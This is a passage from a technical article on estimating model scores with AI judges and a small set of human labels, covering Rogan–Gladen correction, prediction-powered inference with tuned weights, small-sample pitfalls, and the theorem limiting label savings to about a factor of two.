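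In their simulations, Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as the efficient estimator's when the judge's sensitivity and specificity were both 0.6 (J = 0.2). They also tested the methods on human votes from Chatbot Arena that compared Claude Opus 4 with three other models. For each pair, they used 10% of the votes (41 to 49) as labels and two OpenAI models as judges. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the efficient estimator's 90% intervals for the win rate averaged 27 to 30 percentage points wide, while the Rogan–Gladen intervals averaged 76 to 96. By the standard formula, 45 labels without a judge would give an interval about 25 points wide, so judges this weak added little even with the best correction.

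Rogan–Gladen is still useful when an evaluator has no random sample of labels for the model being evaluated, as in the HIV survey. The error rates then have to come from elsewhere, such as labelled answers from an earlier model, and the estimate relies on the assumption that the judge errs at the same rates on the new model.

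## Prediction-powered inference

Tenenbein's method sorts answers by verdict, which works well when a judge has only a few possible verdicts. AI researchers more often use prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Prediction-Powered Inference*. They designed it for scientists who have many machine-learning predictions, for example of protein structures or galaxy shapes, but few accurate measurements. An AI judge's verdict is a prediction of the expert's label, so PPI also applies to evaluation.

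The idea behind PPI predates the name. Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that for averages, PPI is the same as the "difference estimator" from survey sampling. Dorner and colleagues credit Chaganty and co-authors with proposing in 2018 an equivalent method for evaluating language systems.

### Averaging the verdicts and correcting the average

The evaluator first averages the judge's verdicts on the unlabelled answers. In the running example's sample, the judge passed 85.9% of the 9,700.

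Next, for each labelled answer, the evaluator subtracts the verdict from the label. The gap is +1 if the judge failed a correct answer, −1 if it passed a wrong one, and 0 if the verdict was right. Among the 300 labelled answers, the judge failed 25 correct ones and passed 9 wrong ones, so the average gap is (25 − 9)/300, or +5.3 points. Adding this to the average verdict gives 91.2%.

PPI estimate = average verdict on unlabelled answers + average of (label − verdict) on labelled answers

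The estimate is unbiased, and the proof takes two lines:

expected average verdict = r, and expected average gap = b − r

r + (b − r) = b

The proof doesn't depend on how accurate the judge is. A poor judge makes the estimate noisier but doesn't bias it.

The two averages come from different answers, so their variances add up:

variance = r(1 − r)/N + [(1 − A) − (r − b)²]/n

The second term is the variance of the gap. The gap is +1 or −1 on the share of answers where judge and expert disagree, which makes its average square 1 − A, and subtracting the square of its mean gives the variance. For the running example, the standard error is

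√(0.1218/9,700 + 0.1002/300) = 0.0186

or 1.86 points. The 300 labels alone had a standard error of 1.73 points, so using 9,700 verdicts has made the estimate worse. An evaluator could have matched it with 260 labels and no judge.

This happens because PPI replaces the variance of the label, 0.090, with the variance of the gap, 0.100. The model is wrong on 10% of the questions and the judge is wrong about 10.2% of the answers, so the judge's mistakes add at least as much noise as the model's. Even with unlimited verdicts, plain PPI would help on this model only if the judge agreed with the labels more than 90.8% of the time, and it agrees 89.8% of the time. The same judge would help with a model whose true score is 50%, where plain PPI would lower the standard error from 2.9 points to 2.5.

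### Choosing a weight for the verdicts

Rearranging the PPI formula makes the problem easier to see:

PPI estimate = average label + (average verdict on unlabelled answers − average verdict on labelled answers)

As with Tenenbein's method, the lower pass rate of the labelled answers (83.3%, against 85.9% for the others) is a sign that the average label of 88.7% is too low. Plain PPI adds the full 2.5-point difference to this average, which is too much. An answer that passes has a 96.5% chance of being correct, and one that fails still has a 50.7% chance, so one extra point in the pass rate corresponds to only about 0.46 points in the true score.

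Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solved this by multiplying the adjustment by a weight, λ:

tuned estimate = average label + λ × (average verdict on unlabelled answers − average verdict on labelled answers)

A weight of 0 ignores the judge and a weight of 1 gives plain PPI. Any fixed weight leaves the estimate unbiased, because the expected difference between the two average verdicts is zero.

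The best weight is the one that minimises the variance. Let V be the variance of the verdict, r(1 − r) = 0.1218, and let C be the covariance between label and verdict, which measures how far they move together. For yes/no verdicts C = J·b(1 − b), here 0.0558. The variance of the tuned estimate is

[b(1 − b) − 2λC + λ²V(1 + n/N)]/n

Setting the derivative with respect to λ to zero gives

λ = C/[V(1 + n/N)] = 0.0558/(0.1218 × 1.031) = 0.44

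With this weight the standard error is 1.47 points, the same as for Tenenbein's estimator.

In practice the evaluator must also estimate the weight. One way is to multiply the difference between the two shares in Tenenbein's method, 96.4% and 50.0%, by N/(n + N), which gives a weight of 0.45 and an estimate of 89.8%. With the weight calculated this way, tuned PPI and Tenenbein's method always give exactly the same estimate. Angelopoulos and colleagues instead estimate V from all 10,000 verdicts, which here gives a weight of 0.51 and an estimate of 90.0%. The two versions converge as the number of labels grows.

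### How the estimators compare

The Rogan–Gladen estimator also follows this formula, with a weight of 1/J, so the four methods differ only in how much they adjust the average label.

| Method | Weight in this sample | Estimate from this sample | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels alone | 0 | 88.7% | 1.73 points |
| Tuned PPI | 0.45 | 89.8% | 1.47 points |
| Plain PPI | 1 | 91.2% | 1.86 points |
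| Rogan–Gladen | 1.56 | 92.6% | 2.81 points |

Chen and colleagues explain the differences in terms of the expected label given the verdict, which is the probability that the answer is correct. An ideal method would replace each verdict with this probability. Plain PPI uses 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, as if the judge were always right. Tuned PPI fits the difference between the values for a pass and a fail. With only two verdicts, nothing else needs to be fitted, so in large samples tuned PPI reaches the same minimum variance as Tenenbein's method. Maximum likelihood, which fits b, Se and Sp to all the labels and verdicts at once, also reaches this minimum.

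Dorner and colleagues proved that, even with a small sample, no unbiased estimator that uses only random labels and yes/no verdicts can have a lower variance than tuned PPI with the best weight. Their result assumes that the evaluator knows this weight.

The weights also show why Rogan–Gladen came last when Chen and colleagues compared the corrections. Variance rises with distance from the best weight, which is always below 1 for an informative but imperfect judge, and Rogan–Gladen's weight, 1/J, is always above 1. For the same reason, plain PPI beats labels alone only when the best weight is above one half. Tuning the weight helps less when the judge is more accurate. For the MKA judge, the best weight would be about 0.92, so plain PPI would do nearly as well as tuned PPI.

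In simulations with less accurate judges (sensitivity and specificity between 0.6 and 0.8), Chen and colleagues found that tuned PPI typically gave intervals 35–55% narrower than plain PPI. On the Chatbot Arena votes, tuned PPI did about as well as the efficient estimator, but plain PPI's 90% intervals were much wider than intervals computed without the judges, averaging 35 to 44 points.

### Graded scores and information about the questions

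A single weight may not be enough when the judge gives grades instead of a pass or fail. Suppose a judge grades answers from 1 to 5, and experts accept almost none of the answers graded 1 to 3, half of those graded 4, and nearly all of those graded 5. Tuned PPI treats every one-point step as equally important, although the steps from 1 to 2 and from 2 to 3 carry almost no information about whether experts would accept an answer.

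The solution is to use the labelled answers to estimate the expected label for each grade, average these estimates over all the answers, and then add the average difference between the actual and expected labels on the labelled answers. Chen and colleagues simulated this with a judge that grades on a three-point scale and a true quality score on a continuous scale. When the average true scores for the three grades were 1, 2 and 3, all the corrected methods performed equally well. As they raised the third average towards 9, plain PPI gave the widest intervals and tuned PPI the next widest. Estimating each grade separately or fitting a smooth curve gave the narrowest intervals. The intervals from all of these methods contained the true value about as often as they should.

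Dorner and colleagues consistently improved the precision of tuned PPI on MMLU by using the judge's confidence. They used the probability that Llama 3.1 405B assigned to the evaluated model's answer, instead of only checking whether the two models chose the same option.

The regression can also include facts about the questions, such as their subject or length. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) describes methods that use a different weight for each group of questions, or replace the weight with a flexible function. These help when the judge or the model is more reliable on some subjects than others, but the gain can be small. If the model in the running example scored 98% on maths questions and 82% on an equal number of law questions, knowing the subject alone would reduce the variance of a label only from 0.090 to 0.084. A flexible regression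 also has more quantities to estimate, and 300 labels spread over five grades and ten subjects would leave only six per combination.

### Conditions for a valid estimate

PPI makes no assumptions about the judge's accuracy, but the labelled answers must be representative of the rest. The simplest way to ensure this is to choose them at random. Suppose instead that the experts skip half of the model's wrong answers, perhaps because subtle mistakes take too long to check. If the true score is 90%, estimates from the labels alone would centre on 94.7%, and those from tuned PPI on 93.8%. The judge's verdicts remove only a small part of the bias, and collecting more verdicts would not help. Song and colleagues found the same problem in data on house prices, where every method they tried, including the one that ignored the predictions, was biased when the chance of a price being recorded depended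 on the price itself.

The labeled outputs must also come from the model under test. With this judge's error rates, a model with a true score of 70% has a pass rate of 73.4%, so its correction is −3.4 points. An evaluator who applied that correction to the 90% model would report 82.4%, which is further from its true score than the raw pass rate of 85.8%.

The third condition is that nobody has used the labelled answers to build the judge. If an evaluator rewrote the judge's instructions until its verdicts matched the 300 labels, the judge would make fewer mistakes on those answers than on the other 9,700, and the correction would be too small. Song and colleagues call this "double-dipping", and in the house-price data it produced intervals that were too narrow and missed the true value too often. An evaluator can avoid this by developing the judge on one set of labels and estimating its errors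 on another. Cross-fitting does something similar with a single set, by training the judge on part of the labels, measuring its errors on the rest, and then rotating the parts.

The results may not show when these conditions fail. The 93.8% estimate in the example above looks plausible, and so would its confidence interval. Song and colleagues say the data largely can't show whether labelling was random and the judge was built separately, and they advise justifying both through the design of the study. An evaluator can do this by using a random number generator to choose which answers to label, having experts mark every one of them, and fixing the judge's instructions beforehand.

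### When there are too few labels

Angelopoulos and colleagues wrote that tuned PPI always improves on labels alone, but their proof applies only as the number of labels becomes large. With few labels, the estimated weight can be far from the best one.

Eyre and Madras (2024), in *Regression for the Mean*, tested this on a dataset of more than 50,000 prompts and answers, with human labels showing whether the language model had refused. They repeatedly drew a small set of labels and 1,000 automatic predictions, and used them to estimate how often each model refused. Tuned PPI had about 30% less error than labels alone for one group of answers, but up to 20% more for another.

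The best weights for these two groups were similar, but the predictions varied twice as much in the group where PPI succeeded. The weight is the slope of a regression line that predicts the label from the verdict, which is their covariance divided by the variance of the verdicts. If this variance is small, any error in the covariance has a large effect on the weight. Strong models are likely to cause this problem, because a judge will pass most of their answers. In the running example, 20 random labels would include only about three answers that the judge failed and two that were actually wrong.

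Eyre and Madras used ridge regression to reduce the problem. It adds a constant to the denominator, which pulls the weight towards zero. They also fitted an S-shaped curve, which suits yes/no labels better than a straight line. In the group where tuned PPI had 20% more error than labels alone, both alternatives had about 10% less error than labels alone. The relative gains over labels alone were largest at around 20 labels, and with more labels the ridge version nearly matched ordinary tuned PPI.

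Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) calculated exactly how much variance comes from estimating the weight in *No Free Lunch*. They analysed a version that splits the labels in half, estimates a weight from each half, applies it to the other half, and averages the two results. If the labels and verdicts follow a bell curve, this version improves on labels alone only when their correlation is above 1/√(n/2 − 2), or 0.35 for n = 20 labels. Without splitting, the threshold is 1/√(n − 2), or 0.24.

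When nearly all labels are 1, the required sample can be much larger. For the running example's correlation of 0.53, the bell-curve rule with splitting requires only 12 labels, but the exact formula for yes/no data gives 36. With 20 labels, the split version would have a standard error of 7.4 points, compared with 6.7 for labels alone. With 300 labels, estimating the weight adds only about 0.03 points to the standard error of 1.47.

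Using all the labels for both purposes is simpler but introduces a small bias. In the running example, a formula derived by Mani and colleagues gives an upward bias of 1.6 points with 20 labels and 0.1 points with 300.

The usual confidence interval for this version is also misleading. Its variance formula starts with the estimated variance of the labels alone and subtracts an amount that is never negative, so the interval is almost always narrower than the labels-only interval, even if the verdicts are coin flips and using them has made the estimate worse. In a test on protein data, where predictions and measurements had a correlation of 0.81, Mani and colleagues found that these intervals contained the true value only 87% of the time with 20 labels. Splitting the labels brought coverage back to about the level of the labels-only intervals. When labels are scarce, a narrower interval is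 therefore not enough to show that the judge is helping.

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) presents a Python package, evalstats, with safeguards for small samples. The package shrinks the weight when the labels give an uncertain estimate of it, and reports no results when there are fewer than 15 labels. Based on simulations, Arawjo suggests that a judge is worth using if its squared correlation with human labels is at least 0.4, and too poor to use if it is below 0.2. The judge in the running example falls between these thresholds, at 0.28. With 20 labels it would probably do more harm than good, but with 300 it reduces the standard error by about 15%.

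## How judge–label correlation sets the number of labels saved

How many labels a judge saves follows from the variance of the tuned estimate. With the best weight, that variance is

[b(1 − b) − C²/(V(1 + n/N))]/n

where C is again the covariance between label and verdict and V the variance of the verdict. The squared correlation is ρ² = C²/(V·b(1 − b)), so C²/V can be replaced by ρ²·b(1 − b), and 1/(1 + n/N) is the same as N/(n + N). This gives

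variance = b(1 − b)/n × [1 − ρ²·N/(n + N)]

The part before the brackets is the variance of the labels alone. Dividing it by the whole expression gives

label-saving factor = 1/(1 − ρ²·N/(n + N))

In the running example, this factor is 1/(1 − 0.284 × 0.97) = 1.38, the same as for Tenenbein's method, so 300 labels used with the judge give the same precision as 414 labels without it.

### The limit on what more verdicts can add

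With unlimited verdicts, the factor is 1/(1 − ρ²), as given earlier. The evaluator then needs only a share 1 − ρ² of the labels, so the judge can save at most a share ρ² of them.

| ρ | ρ² | Factor with unlimited verdicts | What 300 labels are worth with 9,700 more verdicts | What 300 labels are worth with unlimited verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 1.3 | 396 | 400 |
| 0.70 | 0.49 | 2.0 | 572 | 588 |
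| 0.90 | 0.81 | 5.3 | 1,400 | 1,579 |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 10.3 | 2,408 | 3,077 |

The savings grow slowly at first and then steeply as the judge's correlation with the true labels rises. A correlation of 0.5 saves a quarter of the labels, and a correlation of 0.71 saves half. A judge no more accurate than the model it evaluates can save at most half.

For a mediocre judge, the gains from extra verdicts shrink quickly. In the running example, 300 extra verdicts make the 300 labels worth 350, and 3,000 make them worth 404. Going from 9,700 extra verdicts to a million adds the equivalent of only five labels. With a better judge, extra verdicts stay useful for longer, as the last two rows of the table show.

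An evaluator can also start with a target and calculate how many human ratings are needed to reach it. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) gives an example in which 65 human ratings are enough when the judge has a squared correlation of 0.70 and provides 2,000 verdicts. By the formula above, those 65 ratings combined with the verdicts give about the same precision as 200 human ratings alone.

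Adding more judges may not help much either. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured how much the errors of nine judges from seven model families overlapped on 1,000 items from a language-understanding dataset. The judges tended to make the same mistakes, so the nine provided about as much information as two independent judges. The panel did not meaningfully outperform its best single member on any of the datasets tested.

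### Why no other estimator saves more

Dorner and colleagues proved that no unbiased estimator can beat tuned PPI when labels are random and verdicts are yes or no. They used the Cramér–Rao bound, a standard theorem that sets a minimum variance for any unbiased estimator. This minimum depends on the Fisher information, which measures how strongly the probabilities of the observed data change when the unknown quantities change.

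Here the unknowns are b, Se and Sp. Information from independent observations adds up, so the total is n times the information in a labelled answer plus N times the information in an unlabelled verdict. Chen and colleagues write out both. A labelled answer carries separate information about each of the three unknowns, and with labels alone the minimum variance for b is b(1 − b)/n. An unlabelled verdict is a pass with probability r and a fail otherwise, so it carries information only about r. However many verdicts the evaluator collects, they supply a single equation in three unknowns:

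r = b·Se + (1 − b)(1 − Sp)

Suppose the judge passes fewer of the labelled answers than of the others, as it did in the example (83.3% against 85.9%). The sample may contain too few correct answers, in which case the evaluator should raise the estimate of b. Or the judge may have made more harsh mistakes than usual on these particular answers, which is no reason to raise it. The variance of a verdict divides in the same way:

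r(1 − r) = b(1 − b)J² + b·Se(1 − Se) + (1 − b)·Sp(1 − Sp)

0.122 = 0.035 + 0.066 + 0.021

The first term comes from the mix of correct and wrong answers, and the other two come from the judge's chance errors on each kind. The first term is 28% of the total, and this share equals ρ². Only this part of a difference in pass rates reflects the true score.

Combining the two kinds of information gives a minimum variance of b(1 − b)/n × [1 − ρ²·N/(n + N)], which equals the variance of tuned PPI with the best weight.

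This limit would not apply if the evaluator knew Se and Sp in advance, because b would then be the only unknown in the equation and the evaluator could compute it from the verdicts alone.

### Why high agreement can save nothing

Squaring the earlier formula for the correlation gives

ρ² = b(1 − b)J²/(r(1 − r))

The judge–label correlation depends on the model as well as the judge. The table shows the running example's judge (sensitivity 0.92, specificity 0.70) applied to models of different strengths.

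| True score | Agreement | ρ² | Factor with unlimited verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 81.0% | 0.40 | 1.68 |
| 70% | 85.4% | 0.41 | 1.70 |
| 90% | 89.8% | 0.28 | 1.40 |
| 95% | 90.9% | 0.19 | 1.23 |
| 99% | 91.8% | 0.05 | 1.05 |

Agreement is higher for stronger models because they give more correct answers, which this judge recognises better than wrong ones. Above 70%, the number of labels saved falls. When nearly all answers are correct, most of the judge's fail verdicts are mistakes, so a fail is weaker evidence that an answer is wrong.

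The extreme case is a judge that ignores the answers and passes 95% of them at random. On a model with a true score of 95%, it agrees with the labels whenever it passes a correct answer or fails a wrong one:

A = 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905

This judge has 90.5% agreement and zero bias, but J and ρ are both zero, so it saves no labels. Dorner and colleagues proved that such a judge exists for every agreement rate from 50% up to but not including 100%. The lack of bias doesn't help because the evaluator doesn't know about it, and checking for it takes as many labels as measuring the score directly.

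Other judges with the same agreement rate can be much more useful. On the same 95%-accurate model, a judge that fails every wrong answer and 10% of the correct ones also has 90.5% agreement, but its ρ² is 0.31 and its factor is 1.45. On a 50%-accurate model, a judge with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.905 has a factor of 2.9.

Dorner and colleagues suggest balanced agreement as an alternative. It is the average of sensitivity and specificity, (Se + Sp)/2, so it gives correct and wrong answers equal weight however many there are of each. The random judge scores 0.5, the same as a coin flip. Since J is twice the balanced agreement minus 1, their bounds on the savings for any judge better than chance can be written as

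4b(1 − b)J² ≤ ρ² ≤ J

The lower bound holds because r(1 − r) is never more than one quarter. The upper bound holds because ρ² equals J times the difference between the share of correct answers among those the judge passes and the share among those it fails. This difference cannot exceed 1, so ρ² cannot exceed J. In the running example, ρ² is 0.62 × (0.965 − 0.507) = 0.28.

For this judge, the bounds are 0.14 and 0.62, which correspond to factors of 1.2 and 2.6. In Dorner and colleagues' experiments, the actual savings were consistently much closer to the lower bound. The upper bound also means that ρ² cannot exceed either Se or Sp. A judge that catches only 30% of wrong answers can save at most 30% of the labels, even if it never marks a correct answer wrong.

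Many studies report Cohen's kappa, which adjusts agreement for the amount expected by chance. For yes/no verdicts from a judge better than chance, kappa is at most ρ, and equals ρ when the judge has no bias. Squaring a published kappa therefore gives a cautious estimate of the share of labels saved. In the running example, kappa is 0.52 and ρ is 0.53.

### The evalstats simulations

Arawjo ran simulations for the evalstats package to find out whether high agreement makes raw judge scores safe to use and how good a judge must be to save a useful number of labels.

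For the first question, Arawjo simulated groups of items with the same true quality, so any difference a statistical test found between them was a false positive. A standard test should produce these 5% of the time. The simulated judges had varying amounts of random noise, and some favoured one group over another. The datasets had 60 to 400 items, with 15 to 80 human labels.

On ratings from 1 to 5, tests on raw judge scores produced the most false positives when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90 on common measures, a range researchers conventionally call "almost perfect". The false-positive rate returned to 5% only when agreement was above 0.99. For yes/no labels, a higher kappa reduced the risk, but in one case the false-positive rate was still about 37% at a kappa of 0.81.

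A noisy judge's scores vary so much that a test rarely detects its favouritism. Less noise increases the judge's agreement with the true labels, but also makes the test more likely to mistake favouritism for a real difference in quality. The bias becomes too small to matter only when agreement is near-perfect. Tests corrected with prediction-powered inference (PPI) had an average false-positive rate of 4.7%.

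Arawjo found the same problem in real data from 860 student essays on four topics. Trained raters' scores did not differ significantly between topics (p = 0.47). Six AI judges from six providers scored the same essays, and their average had a weighted kappa of 0.66 with the human scores in a sample of 30 essays per topic. The raw judge scores did differ significantly between topics (p = 0.0002), largely because the judges overrated essays on one topic. After correction with the human labels, the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.31).

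Arawjo simulated 1,000 items with 15 to 200 human labels and judges of six quality levels. The simulations measured how many labels a test without the judge would need to detect a difference as often as a test with the judge.

| ρ² | Typical label-saving factor in the simulations | Formula with 100 labels and 900 further verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | below 1.25 | 1.22 |
| 0.4 | about 1.5 | 1.56 |
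| 0.6 | about 2.3 | 2.17 |

The results are close to the formula's predictions. Arawjo derived the thresholds of 0.4 and 0.2 from these results. At 0.2, the average factor in the worst setting was only 1.06.

These thresholds depend on a judgement about cost, and they suit small studies better than large ones. With 30 labels and 300 judge scores, a ρ² of 0.4 adds the equivalent of 17 labels, which may not justify the work of setting up a judge. In the running example, even a ρ² of 0.2 would let the evaluator buy 241 labels instead of 300. This would save about $5,000, and the 10,000 judge verdicts would cost around $41 at the highest price in Rao and Callison-Burch's comparison.

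### Estimating the correlation from a pilot

The evaluator needs a value for ρ before deciding how many labels to buy. A judge's record on a similar task gives a first guess, but the correlation can differ considerably from one evaluated model to another. Pooling answers from several models can also give a misleading estimate. If half the answers came from a model that is right 50% of the time and half from one that is right 95% of the time, the judge in the running example would have a pooled ρ² of 0.41, but a ρ² of only 0.19 on the stronger model.

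A pilot avoids this problem. The evaluator labels a small random sample of the new model's answers, counts the four combinations of label and verdict, and calculates

ρ = (correct passed × wrong failed − correct failed × wrong passed)/√(correct × wrong × passed × failed)

This is the phi coefficient, which for yes/no data is the same as the Pearson correlation.

With 50 labels, the result is very uncertain. Both of the following pilots could easily come from the running example.

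| | Pilot A | Pilot B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers passed | 41 | 42 |
| Correct answers failed | 4 | 3 |
| Wrong answers passed | 2 | 1 |
| Wrong answers failed | 3 | 4 |
| Agreement | 88% | 92% |
| ρ² | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Factor with unlimited verdicts | 1.24 | 1.67 |

The pilots differ in only two verdicts, but the judge falls at Arawjo's lower threshold in one and at the upper threshold in the other. The true value is 0.28.

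In large-sample theory, the standard error of ρ estimated from 50 labels in this example is about 0.18. Roughly two thirds of pilots would put ρ between 0.35 and 0.71, which corresponds to factors from 1.1 to 2.0. The usual formula for normally distributed data, (1 − ρ²)/√n, gives a standard error of only 0.10. This is too low because the pilot contains only about five wrong answers, and the estimate depends heavily on how the judge grades them. Even with all 300 labels, the standard error would be 0.07.

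A pilot of this size is usually enough to distinguish a useless judge from an excellent one, but not a poor judge from a fairly good one. However, a wrong estimate of ρ has little effect on the final standard error. Suppose the evaluator wants a standard error of 1.73 points, which would take 300 labels without a judge. Based on pilot A, the evaluator would buy 243 labels in total and get a standard error of 1.64 points. Based on pilot B, the evaluator would buy 182 and get 1.89 points, missing the target by 0.16 points. The evaluator can then recalculate the standard error from the full set of labels and buy more if necessary.

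*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides formulas and an R package, pppower, for planning studies that test for a difference. If the judge is uninformative, the formulas give the same sample size as for a study without a judge. According to the paper, treating the judge's verdicts as true labels during planning makes the required sample look smaller than it is.

The pilot labels can also count toward the final estimate. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) studies designs that divide answers into groups by judge score and use about a fifth of the label budget for a pilot. The evaluator then uses the rest of the budget to label a random sample of the remaining answers in each group. One of the paper's estimators combines both sets of labels and remains unbiased even when the pilot results determine how many further labels each group receives. This requires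 that the evaluator has not used the pilot to rewrite the judge's instructions.

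## The factor-of-two ceiling and its assumptions

The correlation between verdicts and labels determines how many labels a judge saves, but the evaluator has only a rough idea of it before buying any. Dorner and colleagues proved that two more familiar numbers, the judge's agreement and the model's true score, can be enough to limit it. For yes/no verdicts:

if 0.5 ≤ A ≤ b, then ρ² ≤ 0.5

The label-saving factor is at most 1/(1 − ρ²), which under this condition is at most 2, however many verdicts the evaluator collects. When the labels are chosen at random, no unbiased method has a lower variance than tuned PPI with the best weight, so no other unbiased method saves more labels.

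The requirement that A is at least 0.5 excludes judges that are usually wrong. A judge that got every verdict wrong would have zero agreement, but an evaluator who discovered this could reverse its verdicts and have a perfect judge.

### Why the ceiling holds

Dorner and colleagues give two proofs. One uses calculus to find the largest possible ρ². The other is shorter and starts by replacing each verdict with the recalibrated verdict, x, which is the probability that the answer is correct given that verdict. In the running example, a pass becomes 0.965 and a fail becomes 0.507.

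Among answers with the same x, a share x are correct, so the average squared difference between the label and the recalibrated verdict is x(1 − x). The calculation is the same one that gave b(1 − b) as the variance of a label.

Now imagine a random judge that passes each of these answers with probability x. It disagrees with the truth when it passes a wrong answer or fails a correct one, which happens with probability

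(1 − x)x + x(1 − x) = 2x(1 − x)

The squared error is therefore half the expected disagreement. Call this disagreement D when averaged over all the answers. In the running example D is 0.129 and the average squared error is 0.064, which is also the variance that remains in a label once the verdict is known. Dividing it by the original variance gives 1 − ρ²:

1 − ρ² = D/(2b(1 − b)) = 0.129/0.180 = 0.716

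The last step is to show that D cannot be small. The random judge knows nothing about an answer except the original verdict. Anyone in that position has four fixed rules to choose from: follow the verdict, reverse it, pass everything or fail everything. These rules are right A, 1 − A, b and 1 − b of the time. Choosing among them at random cannot beat the best one, and when 0.5 ≤ A ≤ b the best one is to pass everything, which is wrong 1 − b of the time. So D is at least 1 − b, and

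ρ² ≤ 1 − (1 − b)/(2b(1 − b)) = 1 − 1/(2b)

Dorner and colleagues reach the same inequality for D by algebra.

The label-saving factor is then at most 2b, a slightly stricter limit than 2. For the 90% model the limit is 1.8, so matching the precision of 300 labels takes at least 167 labels rather than 150. Even with unlimited verdicts, the judge in the running example has a factor of only 1.40, so the same precision takes 215 labels.

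### Judges that reach the limit and judges that fall far short

A judge reaches the limit of 2b if it marks every wrong answer as wrong, along with an equal number of correct ones. On the 90% model, it would mark 20% of the answers as wrong, half of them mistakenly, and the other 80% as correct.

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct by ground truth | 8,000 | 1,000 | 9,000 |
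| Wrong by ground truth | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Total | 8,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |

The judge agrees with the ground truth on 90% of answers, which is also the model's true score. Every answer the judge passes is correct, so the only remaining uncertainty is about the answers it fails, half of which are correct. These make up a fifth of all answers and have a variance of 0.25, so the remaining variance is 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05. Without the verdicts the variance was 0.09, so the factor is 0.09/0.05 = 1.8. With a 99% model, the same kind of judge would give a factor of 1.98.

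The judge in the running example has almost the same agreement but passes 300 wrong answers, so a pass from it is weaker evidence. This accounts for the gap between 1.40 and 1.8.

The savings nearly disappear when the judge's answers serve as the key, each question has two possible answers, and the model is right wherever the judge is right. The same arrangement reversed the ranking of models earlier. Dorner and colleagues proved that the factor in this arrangement is at most 1.125. It gets that high only when the judge is right barely half the time and the model about three quarters of the time, and it falls as the judge becomes more accurate. Suppose a judge that is right 84% of the time grades a model that is right 90% of the time on 100 questions. The judge passes 94 answers, of which 84 are correct, and fails six, all of them correct. A pass lowers the probability that an answer is correct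 only from 90% to 89.4%, so the evaluator learns almost nothing from most verdicts. The factor is 1.007, so 300 labels with the judge are as informative as 302 without it.

With four options, the factor depends on how often the two models make the same mistake. Kim and colleagues found that on MMLU, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. At that rate, the factor for this pair is about 1.13. If the two models chose the same wrong option only a third of the time, as they would by chance, it would be 1.41.

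### How good a judge must be to save more

Dorner and colleagues also proved a version for judges that are better than the model. If b is at least 0.5 and the judge makes at least ε times as many errors as the model, where ε is no more than 1, then

label-saving factor ≤ 2/ε

The proof is the same except that D is at least ε(1 − b). A tenfold saving therefore requires a judge that makes at most a fifth of the model's errors.

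A judge that meets this requirement may still save much less. For yes/no verdicts, the best judge with a given level of agreement errs only by marking correct answers wrong. Calculating this judge's remaining variance as in the table above gives a stricter limit, b(1 + 1/ε). Under this limit, a tenfold saving requires a judge that makes less than about a ninth as many errors as the model. The table applies both limits to the 90% model.

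| Agreement | Judge's errors relative to the model's (ε) | Limit from the theorem | Factor for the best possible yes/no judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2.0 | 2 | 1.35 |
| 90% | 1.0 | 2 | 1.8 |
| 95% | 0.5 | 4 | 2.7 |
| 98% | 0.2 | 10 | 5.4 |
| 99% | 0.1 | 20 | 9.9 |

The MKA judge disagreed with experts on 3.8% of criteria, while the models it graded failed 34%, so the judge made about a ninth as many errors as the models. Because the models scored only 66%, the stricter limit is a factor of 6.6. The judge's measured error rates give a factor of about 6.

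Under the stricter formula, a yes/no judge whose agreement is between 50% and 82.8% cannot have a factor above 2, whatever the model's true score. Even in the most favourable case, a model that scores 59% or 41%, the judge needs more than 82.8% agreement to save over half the labels. The three LLM judges that Rao and Callison-Burch tested had 70% to 80% agreement, below this threshold.

### What the condition means

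Someone who passes every answer without reading it agrees with the truth whenever the answer is correct, which happens for a fraction b of answers. The condition A ≤ b therefore means the judge agrees with the truth no more often than this person does.

The condition A ≤ b holds exactly when at least half of the answers the judge fails are correct. This is because, compared with passing everything, the judge gains one agreement for each wrong answer it fails and loses one for each correct answer it fails. In the running example, the judge fails 720 correct answers and 700 wrong ones.

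This gives the evaluator a simple check, although a small sample may not settle it. In the earlier sample of 300 labelled answers, the judge marked 25 correct answers and 25 wrong ones as wrong, which puts it exactly on the boundary. The theorem's limit changes little near the boundary. If the judge makes nine tenths as many errors as the model, instead of the same number, the limit rises only from 2 to 2.2.

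A good judge can meet the theorem's condition simply because the questions are easy for the evaluated model, regardless of which model is newer or more capable in general. A judge with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.97 has a factor of 3.7 on a model that scores 90%, but only 1.9 on one that scores 97% and 1.3 on one that scores 99%. As models approach full marks on a benchmark, the factor for any judge with a fixed error rate eventually falls below two.

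In pairwise comparisons, by contrast, b is a win rate. Two well-matched models each win about half the time, so nearly any useful judge has an agreement above b, and the theorem's limit of 2 does not apply. The savings may still be small. For example, a judge that correctly identifies 80% of wins and 80% of losses has a ρ² of 0.36, which gives a factor of 1.56.

On multiple-choice questions, a judge's agreement can be higher than its own accuracy. If the judge and the model choose different wrong options, the judge correctly marks the model's answer wrong, although its own answer is also wrong. In the four-option example above, the 84% judge has an agreement of 88% when the two models share 60% of their mistakes, and 90.7% when they share a third. The second figure is above the model's 90%, so the condition no longer holds, even though the judge is the weaker model. Evaluators should therefore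 compare the model's score with the judge's agreement on that model's answers, rather than with the judge's score on the benchmark.

The proof doesn't require the judge to be an AI model, and Dorner and colleagues point out that the result also applies to crowdworkers. If the majority vote of a group of crowdworkers is less accurate than the model they grade, their votes can replace at most half the expert labels.

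### Benchmarks where most answers are wrong

The theorem covers models with a true score of at least 50%, but a matching result for harder benchmarks follows from it. Swap the labels, so that 1 means wrong and 0 means correct, and swap the verdicts in the same way. The true score becomes 1 − b, and sensitivity and specificity trade places. Agreement and correlation stay the same. The theorem then gives

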